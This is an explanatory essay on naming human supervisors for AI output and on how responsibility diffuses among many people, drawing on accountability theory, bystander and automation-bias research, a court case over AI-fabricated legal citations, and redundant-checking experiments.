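# Assigning human supervisors to AI output and keeping responsibility from being spread too thin

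## What does it mean to make one person accountable for an AI system's output?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually assign people to check what it produces. Human oversight is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can correct or stop it. A named supervisor is a specific person whom the organisation assigns to oversee the system's output and to answer for that oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework drawing on computer science, psychology and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation must explicitly designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is difficult largely because several people usually handle an AI system's output before it has any effect, and people who share a duty often do less about it than one person alone would.

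In a hypothetical factory, an AI system inspects 6,000 circuit boards in an eight-hour shift and flags 5% of them, 300 boards, as faulty. A line inspector looks at each flagged board, one every 96 seconds on average, and either confirms the flag, which takes the board out of the batch, or dismisses it. A shift supervisor then releases the batch. A process engineer set the threshold, the fault score above which the system flags a board, and an outside vendor supplied the model that produces the scores. One day a faulty board reaches a customer.

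The board may have got out in one of two ways. Either the system flagged it and the inspector wrongly dismissed the flag, or the system scored it under the threshold and it went out with the 5,700 other boards that no person looked at. In the second case, the inspector never saw it, the supervisor released it with everything else, the engineer set the threshold that let it pass, and the vendor supplied the model that misjudged it. Each of them can truthfully point to somebody else. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce.

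### Responsibility, accountability, authority and liability

The customer's question, "who is responsible?", combines several questions. Responsibility in the narrow sense is the duty to do a task or see that it is done. This duty is forward-looking and comes with a role. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of a driver, who must guard against collisions because she is the driver, and a surgeon, who must guard against harm in the operation. The inspector has this kind of duty, but only for the flagged boards. What others can fairly ask a person to answer for after the event depends on what the person's role required beforehand, a principle that Baum and colleagues take from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.

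Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome after it happens and to face consequences for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government (Bovens, 2007), describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court or an audit office. By this test, a computer log of who pressed "release" is useful evidence, but the supervisor is accountable only if the plant manager can call them in, ask why the batch went out and act on the answer. Bovens sides with scholars who require the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only passing on information. Others think that reporting and debate are enough.

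An AI system cannot be the accountable actor, because accountability requires that the actor can face consequences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that nobody can currently dismiss such a system or revoke its professional licence, and that it cannot compensate the people it harms.

A person can be answerable for an AI system's output without being to blame for it. Baum and colleagues argue for a strict kind of answerability, under which a person who sets an AI agent to work must justify the instructions and limits they gave it even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Their running example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, but the distinction also applies in the factory. A supervisor who followed a sound release procedure still owes the plant manager an explanation, which may be entirely satisfactory.

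Authority is the recognised power to reject, override or stop what an AI system proposes or does. Gaube and colleagues keep it apart from responsibility in a template they offer for documenting oversight. A power such as halting the system goes under authority, while the tasks an overseer must perform go under responsibility. In the factory the division might look like this:

| | Responsibility | Authority | Accountability |
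|---|---|---|---|
| Line inspector | Examine every flagged board | Can confirm or dismiss a flag | To the shift supervisor, for those decisions |
| Shift supervisor | See that inspection took place before release | Can hold the batch | To the plant manager, for the release |
| Process engineer | Set a suitable threshold and keep it suitable | Can change the threshold | To the plant manager, for the setting |
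| Vendor | Supply a model that performs as agreed | Can change the model | To the factory, under the contract |

Legal liability (exposure to damages, fines or other legal penalties) need not follow any of these columns. The customer may well claim against the company that sold the board, even though the company's directors have never seen it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) treats liability as a matter for each jurisdiction and its institutions, separate from both a manager's accountability and the authority to act.

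A person can hold one of these without the others. An inspector who notices that the system keeps missing the same cracked joint has a duty to check boards but no authority to change the threshold. A technician walking past may be allowed to press the stop button without a duty to watch the line. The shift supervisor has to account for the release even though the engineer chose the threshold and the vendor built the model. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* describes the general problem that people may have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change.

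The organisation also has duties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that, for systems the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider (the vendor, in the example) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in professional activity, must assign people with the skill to oversee it. Assigning someone does not shift the organisation's accountability onto that person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under data-protection law, a reviewer's approval leaves the organisation as accountable as before. The book presents this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's work.

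Making one person accountable for an AI system's output therefore means making them accountable only for overseeing it. The named supervisor answers for whether the checks took place and whether anyone held the batch when there was reason to, while the engineer still answers for the threshold. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that responsibility should follow control over the action, knowledge of the risk, the capacity to prevent harm and the duties formally assigned, and that every autonomous scientific system should have a "responsibility map". If the factory adopted that rule, the shift supervisor would be a sensible choice only if someone told them how many faulty boards the system tends to miss and they could hold a batch based on that information.

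### Accepting a suggestion and stopping an action

How much authority a supervisor has in practice depends partly on what happens when the supervisor does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the person a gate if the system only makes a suggestion and the process waits until the person accepts it. They call the person a switch if the system acts by default and the person can only step in to stop or change the action. The more common names are human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". The two roles are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the human a different kind of role.

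In the factory, a flagged board waits in a tray until the inspector rules on it, and the batch waits for the supervisor's signature, so both people are gates. If the line instead scrapped each flagged board after thirty seconds unless the inspector pressed a key, the inspector would be a switch. If the inspector left for coffee, the old line would stop, while the new one would scrap every flagged board, sound or not. An absent gatekeeper is easy to notice because the line stops, but a careless one is not, because clicking without looking leaves the same record as clicking after looking.

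For this reason, Baum and Laux do not count a required signature as oversight merely because the process cannot continue without it. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whose preparation and position allow them to monitor the operation and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, oversight is always a switch. That seems too strict as a matter of ordinary language, since a supervisor who reads the test data before signing is surely overseeing something, but their warning about approving without real review holds either way. They also allow one person to both run and oversee the process, though the familiarity that comes from running it may reduce the critical distance an overseer needs.

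The power to adjust a system or switch it off is also limited because it affects only later output. An engineer who reviews a week of customer returns and lowers the threshold for flagging boards will catch more faulty ones the next week, but can do nothing about the one already sold.

### Diffusion, loafing and automation bias

People feel less personally responsible for acting when others could also act, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom and played them a recording in which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could also hear it.

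Part of the explanation was that the duty to help, and the blame for not helping, are shared among everyone present. A person who cannot see the others may also assume that one of them has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference explained little of their inaction.

A larger group also has more possible helpers, which could make up for each person being less likely to help. Darley and Latané calculate the chance that at least one person helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where each of *n* onlookers helps independently with probability *P*. For five onlookers at 31% each, that is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost exactly the figure for one person who felt alone. Having five onlookers instead of one therefore made help slower without making it more likely. At 45 seconds, the calculated chance of help was about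 50% with one onlooker and zero with five.

There were only 13 students in each of these two groups, but later research supports the finding. *Bystander Effect*, a teaching chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with under 53% in groups. Later experiments found that a shared group identity can make onlookers more willing to help. Responding to a stranger's seizure differs from checking quality with colleagues, but when Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers. In the factory, the inspector may trust the supervisor to catch any missed defects, while the supervisor may sign because the inspector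 has already checked the boards.

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named it in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, for which they asked students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the combined sound pressure of their members' solo efforts, and groups of six produced 40%. Some of that loss was bad coordination, since voices can interfere with each other or be out of time. An earlier rope-pulling experiment by Ingham and colleagues avoided this problem by blindfolding people and having them pull alone. They pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling, and at 85% when they believed several were.

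The partner can also be a machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an inspector overlooks a visibly cracked joint that the system did not flag. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an inspector scraps a sound board because the system rejected it, even though good test readings are in plain view.

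In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka (1998) measured both kinds of error in students doing a simulated flight task. Of six events that an automated aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did somewhat better than those without it, so the result is not a reason to remove the aid. Students who made more errors of either kind were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". This looks much like diffusion of responsibility with the machine as the other bystander, though the correlation doesn't show whether the attitude or the errors came first.

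### Nobody checks, or nobody answers

Failing to check an AI system's output is easily confused with failing to make anyone answer for it. In a factory that uses an AI system to screen boards, the inspector and the supervisor might both work conscientiously and still miss a faulty one. If no one is responsible for explaining what the system lets through, the customer's complaint gets passed around the company. Naming a supervisor to answer for the output would fix that. But the supervisor might then sign every release form without reading it, so that the plant manager knows whom to call in but nobody has checked the batch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a person who approves in name only, after the machine has done everything else, can make a process look accountable when nobody has really reviewed it. Adding another name to the form would not help here. The supervisor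 needs the time, information, competence and authority to check the batch, and then has to check it.

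## Why can responsibility disappear when many people share an automated decision?

When a faulty circuit board reaches a customer, the inspector, the supervisor, the engineer and the vendor may each have an excuse that is partly true. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980) named this kind of problem "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejects the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole group, and argues for judging what each person did.

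### Blaming the top or blaming the group

If responsibility always falls on the highest person in the chain of authority, the plant manager has to answer for the board. Wikisum's *Thompson*, an archived set of student notes on the 1980 paper, lists two objections. Superiors control their subordinates imperfectly, so it is wrong to blame them for everything a subordinate does. Politicians are also suspiciously willing to "accept full responsibility", because doing so cuts short the inquiry into who was at fault and often does them little harm. A plant manager who apologises for the whole factory could benefit in the same way.

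Blaming the group means holding either everyone equally responsible or only the organisation responsible. In both cases, an engineer who protested about a bad threshold is treated no better than one who kept quiet. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts fining organisations, which can pay compensation whether or not they count as moral agents, but objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, since its members still bear the consequences and have to put things right. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately declining to assign individual blame, because he thinks its stated aim of giving a full account and identifying lessons was a reason to look at individuals.

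Thompson holds that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. People in an organisation can therefore offer the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true. But this excuses one person only by assuming that others would have been responsible instead, and since each of them could say the same, nobody would be responsible.

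Thompson therefore loosens the test, following the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. An action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce it. If two supervisors both sign a release form when either signature would have been enough, neither signature was necessary. But each would have been necessary if the other supervisor had not signed, so both helped to cause the release.

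He also limits ignorance as an excuse. Executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee that particular one. People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that all their options were unpleasant, so we should ask which options they had. A supervisor under pressure to ship may have been unable to hold every doubtful batch but able to send a few boards for testing.

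Thompson concedes that this has limits. In a large disaster, the harm can seem out of proportion to the individual faults, even when they are added together. He proposes appointing specific people to monitor the organisation's structure and change it where it is likely to fail, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect this duty. These people need to be both independent and well informed, which is hard to combine because the best inside information often comes from friends in the organisation. He notes the irony that his solution adds more people, though with more precisely defined duties. A named supervisor of an AI system has a similar role, except that Thompson's overseers monitor how people organise the work and need not examine each piece of output.

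### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four barriers in the context of machine learning, where developers fit a system's behaviour to data instead of writing out its rules.

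Many people already contributed to a typical piece of software in 1996, because companies assembled programs from modules that different teams or companies had written. Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data and define the task, others train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and others monitor it in use. Developers also often start from a model that many people at a large technology company have already built and trained. A bias in the data can grow when developers later choose a model, which makes it hard to attribute the harm to either stage. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

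Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming that is nobody's fault. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because every useful model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, both in testing and in use. Its developers could dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected.

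They could also use the computer as a scapegoat, the third barrier, by pointing out that the system is performing exactly as promised. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions. People decided that the 6% error rate was good enough, even though it feels like a property of the machine. The same goes for the factory's threshold, which the engineer chose.

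The last barrier is that software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability in the terms of service. Some also refuse independent audits on the ground that their systems are trade secrets. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim even if nobody can prove fault. That would give companies a reason to take care, but it wouldn't by itself explain how the harm happened.

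### When several companies control one system

Much of this discussion assumes that one organisation puts the system together, even if it buys some of the parts. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, think this assumption is increasingly out of date, because developers now build products from services that other companies continue to run. An application sends data to an AI provider, which runs the model on its own computers, returns a result and keeps control of the model throughout. For example, one company sells universities exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service.

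Each company in such a chain depends on what the others do. Yet the companies may never have decided to work together, and each may know little about those even one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what a company can see its "accountability horizon". The participants and the data flows between them also keep changing, and more and more chains run through the same few large providers.

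Suppose the vendor of the factory's inspection system rents its image-recognition model from a cloud company. One night the cloud company updates the model, and the fault scores come out slightly lower. More faulty boards now fall under the threshold, though nobody at the factory has changed anything. The engineer has authority over the threshold and the cloud company over the model, but the cloud company may not know that the factory exists. A list of responsibilities that covered only the factory's own staff would not cover the update. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no concrete remedy. The factory could at least ask in its contract for notice of every update and rerun its tests after each one.

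### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In all these cases somebody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, but it is hard to work out who, and how far each of them is to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a different problem arises when a machine goes on learning in use, because its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control its behaviour well enough to be fairly held responsible. A complete record of who did what would help considerably with the problem of many hands, but in Matthias's case even a perfect record could fail to identify anyone who had enough control.

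Some philosophers deny that this gap exists, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). The main objection is that people can be responsible for a particular error without having foreseen it. Engineers know that learning systems sometimes go wrong in unexpected ways, so whoever chose to install one, let it keep learning and give it a job in which errors matter can answer for that choice. Thompson's standard for negligence supports the same conclusion, since it requires only that mistakes of that kind were likely. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees likewise think it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle, although they are writing about people acting together, not machines.

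A defender of the responsibility gap can reply that this shows only that people are responsible for taking reasonable care. Suppose they tested the system thoroughly, limited what it could do and watched it closely, but it still caused harm in a way that no competent engineer would have expected. Installing the system was a cause of the harm, but they were not to blame for it, and punishing them would be unfair.

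The reply seems right about blame, but it doesn't show that all responsibility is missing, which is what the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. Even if nobody is to blame, the people who set the system to work can still owe an explanation, as Baum and colleagues argue, and a strict-liability rule can still make the company pay. People also probably use the gap as an excuse more often than it occurs. An inspection system that misses a certain proportion of faulty boards is unlikely to create such a gap, because the error is foreseeable and the factory can measure its rate.

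### Putting a number on causal responsibility

Thompson's loosened test can show that two people both helped to cause an outcome, but not how close each of them came to deciding it. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure of this. They count how many other things would have had to be different before this person's choice alone decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is

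1/(*k* + 1).

Someone whose choice was no cause of the outcome scores 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it by switching. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

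These scores are not shares of a fixed total. For example, the six winning voters in the close election have a combined score of 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the measure, cautions that it does not behave like a probability. The measure is consistent with Thompson's view in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

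Now suppose the factory puts three inspectors in a row, and a flagged board goes out only if all three pass it. All three pass a faulty one. If any of them had rejected it, it would have stayed in the factory whatever the other two did. So *k* is 0 for each inspector, and each scores 1. Chockler and Halpern do not discuss this case, but it follows directly from their definition. The result depends on the rule for combining the inspectors' decisions:

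| Rule for releasing a board | Other decisions that must change (*k*) | Score of each inspector when all three pass it |
|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the three must pass it | 1 | 1/2 |
| One pass is enough | 2 | 1/3 |

Adding inspectors in a row may therefore make each of them feel less responsible, as the bystander experiments suggest, but under the first rule it doesn't make any of them less of a cause. An inspector who thinks "there are two more after me" is right that the board has two more chances of being caught and wrong to conclude that their own decision matters only a third as much once everyone has passed it. (This assumes that a rejection sticks. If the supervisor would have overruled any rejection, the supervisor's decision would have had to change as well, and each inspector's score would fall to 1/2.)

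The score also depends on how the investigator describes the events, so two people who agree on all the facts could report different scores. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each of them scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1. Suzy's score would be 1/2 instead if the investigator refused to consider that Billy, whose aim is perfect, might have missed.

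The responsibility score does not depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

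Suppose the last of the factory's three inspectors believes that one in a thousand of the boards reaching them is faulty, and passes one without looking. Their degree of blame for sending out a faulty board is 0.001. If the factory's records show a rate of 2%, and the inspector should have read them, a critic could fairly use 0.02 instead. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be based on either what someone believed or what they should have known, as with a doctor who should have known about a drug's side effects. Either figure makes a single careless pass look trivial, but an inspector who passed 300 such boards without looking would have about a 26% chance of letting at least one faulty board through, even at the lower rate (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26).

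Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of their definition, which also does not account for a person's role. The van driver who delivered the faulty board scores 1 because the board would not have reached the customer without the delivery, but nobody would blame the driver. Thompson explains why by distinguishing one causal factor among many from the cause that people are right to single out. Whether they are right to single someone out depends partly on what they could expect of that person. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the rig workers and still deserve to be singled out for neglecting a duty.

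### *Lacey v. State Farm*

In April 2025 two law firms submitted a brief with false AI-generated citations that nobody at either firm had checked. Their client, former Los Angeles District Attorney Jackie Lacey, was suing her insurer, State Farm (Sawicki, *Ex-LA DA's Atty's AI Use 'Affirmatively Misled' Special Master*, 2025). The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle a dispute over which documents State Farm could withhold. The lawyers' sworn statements, attached to his order (C.D. Cal. 2025), make it possible to trace how the false citations passed from one person to another.

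A partner at one firm, Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial and used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline the brief. He emailed the outline to colleagues at the other firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI. An associate there turned it into a draft. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted that the cases in the outline were "already cite checked", so he checked only the ones he had found himself. A K&L Gates partner then gave general comments on the draft and presumed that finalising it would include a proper citation check. Ellis George finalised the brief, and its partner signed it, assuming that somebody had done the check.

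About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner was at first persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the cited authorities. When he looked them up, he could not confirm two of them, so he emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they sent a revised brief that omitted those two but still contained around half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, they described the two citations as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

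Any one of the three lawyers could have kept the false citations out of the brief by checking the outline's citations and removing the false ones, so each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. Only the Ellis George partner knew at the outset that some of the research had come from AI. But after Wilner's email, all three had good reason to distrust the remaining citations, and Wilner criticized the resubmission with the words "perhaps most egregiously."

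The firms also defended themselves separately. K&L Gates pointed out that its lawyers had not used AI, had no reason to doubt a trusted colleague and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Ellis George argued that its partner was not the main drafter and had expected others to check the citations. Each firm was relying on the other for the check. But the Ellis George partner had signed the brief and so had a clear duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on, and the partner had not made one.

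Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out the briefs and refused Lacey the access to documents she had asked for. He also ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, with about $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could recover the whole sum from either. Lacey was not at fault and owed none of the money, but she lost the motion.

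Wilner did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he thought their admissions were full and sincere. This resembles the collective answer that Thompson rejects, although Wilner had first insisted on finding out who did what. On 15 April he ordered one of two named partners to personally review every citation in the original brief and vouch for the result. By 18 April the two partners and the associate had each gone through the whole brief and listed the errors. They were facing sanctions by then, so it is impossible to tell how much of this new care came from the threat and how much from knowing whose job the check was.

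## Do people check less when a colleague or a machine shares the task?

Each of the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* assumed that somebody else had checked the citations, but nobody knows what any of them would have done working alone. Experiments can compare how people check alone and when they share the task. Many of these experiments come from psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin who study redundant checking, in which two or more people, or a person and a machine, check the same item. They found that people often check less when they share the task, particularly if nobody will look at their individual results or if they can see that a reliable partner has already done the work. In several of the experiments, though, two checkers still caught more errors than one did.

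### Cross-checks in a simulated control room

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people, all but one of them students, three tasks modelled on a chemical-plant operator's work. Participants used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the fluid in a cooling system, and watched an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal the raw data, and a full cross-check meant looking at two readings. If they did not start within five seconds, the next chamber came up and they lost the chance to check.

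The experimenters told some participants that they alone were responsible for all three jobs. They told the others that a crewmate at the next workstation was watching the same automation, that an error either of them found would count for both, and that only the team's result mattered.

Over 144 trials, which took about 48 minutes, people who thought they had a partner made about a quarter fewer full cross-checks than people working alone (84.56 on average, compared with 112.28). The gap grew during the session, as people working alone gradually checked a little more and those who thought they had a partner checked a little less.

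Cymek and colleagues counted a trial as checked by a pair if at least one partner had looked at both readings. By this count, pairs checked 125 trials, 11% more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The paper concludes that loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain that a second person should bring. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant difference in a small sample does not show that pairs and individuals are equal. The result is compatible with either no gain or a useful one. The test also seems to have counted pairs more than once, since it used 36 scores, and 36 people would supply fewer than that once some of them formed pairs. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

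The automation in this experiment never failed, so the results show how often people checked it but not whether they would have noticed a fault. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

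Another group of participants also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than individuals. People with a partner loafed when nobody would find out which of the two had looked, but expecting individual feedback was enough to prevent it. A factory could give the same kind of feedback by recording what each inspector catches and misses, although it would need a way to find the misses.

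### How much loafing cancels out a second checker?

If one inspector working alone detects 70% of faulty boards, a second inspector with the same skill should catch 70% of the remaining 30%, which brings the total to 91%. This assumes that each inspector works as hard as they would alone and that one's misses are unrelated to the other's. Social loafing breaks the first assumption, and cracks that are hard for anyone to see break the second, because both inspectors are likely to miss them.

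The amount of loafing that cancels out the second person is easy to calculate if only the first condition fails. Suppose one person alone detects a share *d* of the faults, and each of two people sharing the task detects a smaller share *p*. Together they miss a fault only when both miss it, so they detect 1 − (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to *d* and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p* = 1 − √(1 − *d*).

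In the 2016 experiment, people working alone checked 112.28 of 144 trials, or 78%. At that rate, a pair does worse than one person alone if each partner checks less than 1 − √0.22, or about 53%, of trials. People with a partner checked 59%, so they loafed a good deal, but not enough to cancel out the benefit of having a second person.

If two people had each independently checked 78% of trials, together they would have covered about 95%, or 137 trials. At 59% each, they would have covered 83%, or roughly 119. The actual pairs covered 125, slightly more than independence predicts, but the difference could easily be chance. By this estimate, loafing removed about half of the gain that a second person could have brought.

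Good checkers have less room for loafing than poor ones:

| Share detected by one person alone | Break-even share for each of two people | Fall in individual performance that cancels out the second person |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 44% |
| 78% | 53% | 32% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

Even a half-hearted colleague will catch some of the many faults missed by someone who finds 40% of them. But if people working alone find 99%, a slight drop in care by both does more harm than a second look does good, because almost nothing is left to find. A 25% drop, as in the 2018 experiments, should cancel out the benefit of a second person only if people working alone find about 89% of failures or more. Those teams did no better than individuals, so either the individuals were already close to that rate, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect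 the benefit.

Adding still more people could make matters worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities, and the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. One of his reasons was that guards might shirk if they could rely on each other. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the calculation. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so that it never reaches zero. Combining the guards as if they were otherwise independent gives these totals:

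| Number of guards | Total effectiveness, subtracting 15 points each time | Total effectiveness, multiplying by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's, the fourth and fifth guards add very little, but the force never becomes useless. Both assumptions start from the same 15%, and neither is based on data. Bunn notes that nobody knows the shape of the real curve, which may differ between facilities, and suggests measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Guards might also be braver in larger groups, since some had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating.

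The 19-point fall in the control-room experiment, from 78% to 59%, was somewhat larger than Sagan assumed for the second person. The experiment used only pairs, so it did not measure the effect of adding a third person.

When people are added to a task, a single cause that defeats them all may be a greater danger than shirking. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system using Sagan's hypotheses. More guards made the simulated system less secure when one cause, such as a guard secretly working with the attackers, could defeat the whole force. Shirking mainly wasted effort and made that problem worse. A comparable problem in the factory would be a badly calibrated test instrument that every inspector relied on.

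### Checking after a colleague

In the control-room experiments, both partners worked at the same time. In a factory or office, one person usually checks after another, as when a supervisor reviews a board that an inspector has already passed. The check is blinded if the second person cannot see the first person's result, and non-blinded otherwise.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tried both versions in a simulated chemical plant where participants checked product quality while doing two other jobs. In the blinded version, neither the first nor the second checker put in less effort than people working alone. In the non-blinded version, the first checkers again worked normally, but the second checkers, who saw the ratings of an almost error-free partner, checked far less and missed more defects. They did not use the saved time to do more of their other work. Pairs still found more defects than individuals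 in both versions.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, repeated the comparison without the side jobs. Participants searched imitation mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and ignored the letter F, which stood for something harmless. The images were blurred except in a small square that followed the mouse, so the program could record how much of each image a participant uncovered and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets, nine in each of four blocks.

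In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants, people working alone found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets per block. First inspectors found 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10, and neither group searched for less time or uncovered less of the images than people working alone. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the pairs found 6.38 targets, or 71%, compared with 40% for individuals. Two people who each found 40% independently would together find about 64%. The extra seven points reflect the slightly higher scores of the people in pairs, and those higher scores may be due to chance. The pairs also raised more false alarms, three in 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

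The partners' computers were not connected, so they never worked together. The result therefore shows how people behave when they believe a stranger is doing the same search. Colleagues who know each other might behave differently.

In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors saw red squares that they believed their partner had placed. A script had actually placed them, marking every target in the first three blocks and none in the fourth. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors searched for almost as long as people working alone, so it would be misleading to say they were loafing. Some of the gap probably arose because first inspectors took extra care, knowing that a colleague would see their marks.

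When the marks stopped in the fourth block, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, a negligible difference. Pairs found 6.06. The second inspectors raised the fewest false alarms of any group. Overall, the blinded and non-blinded pairs did about equally well.

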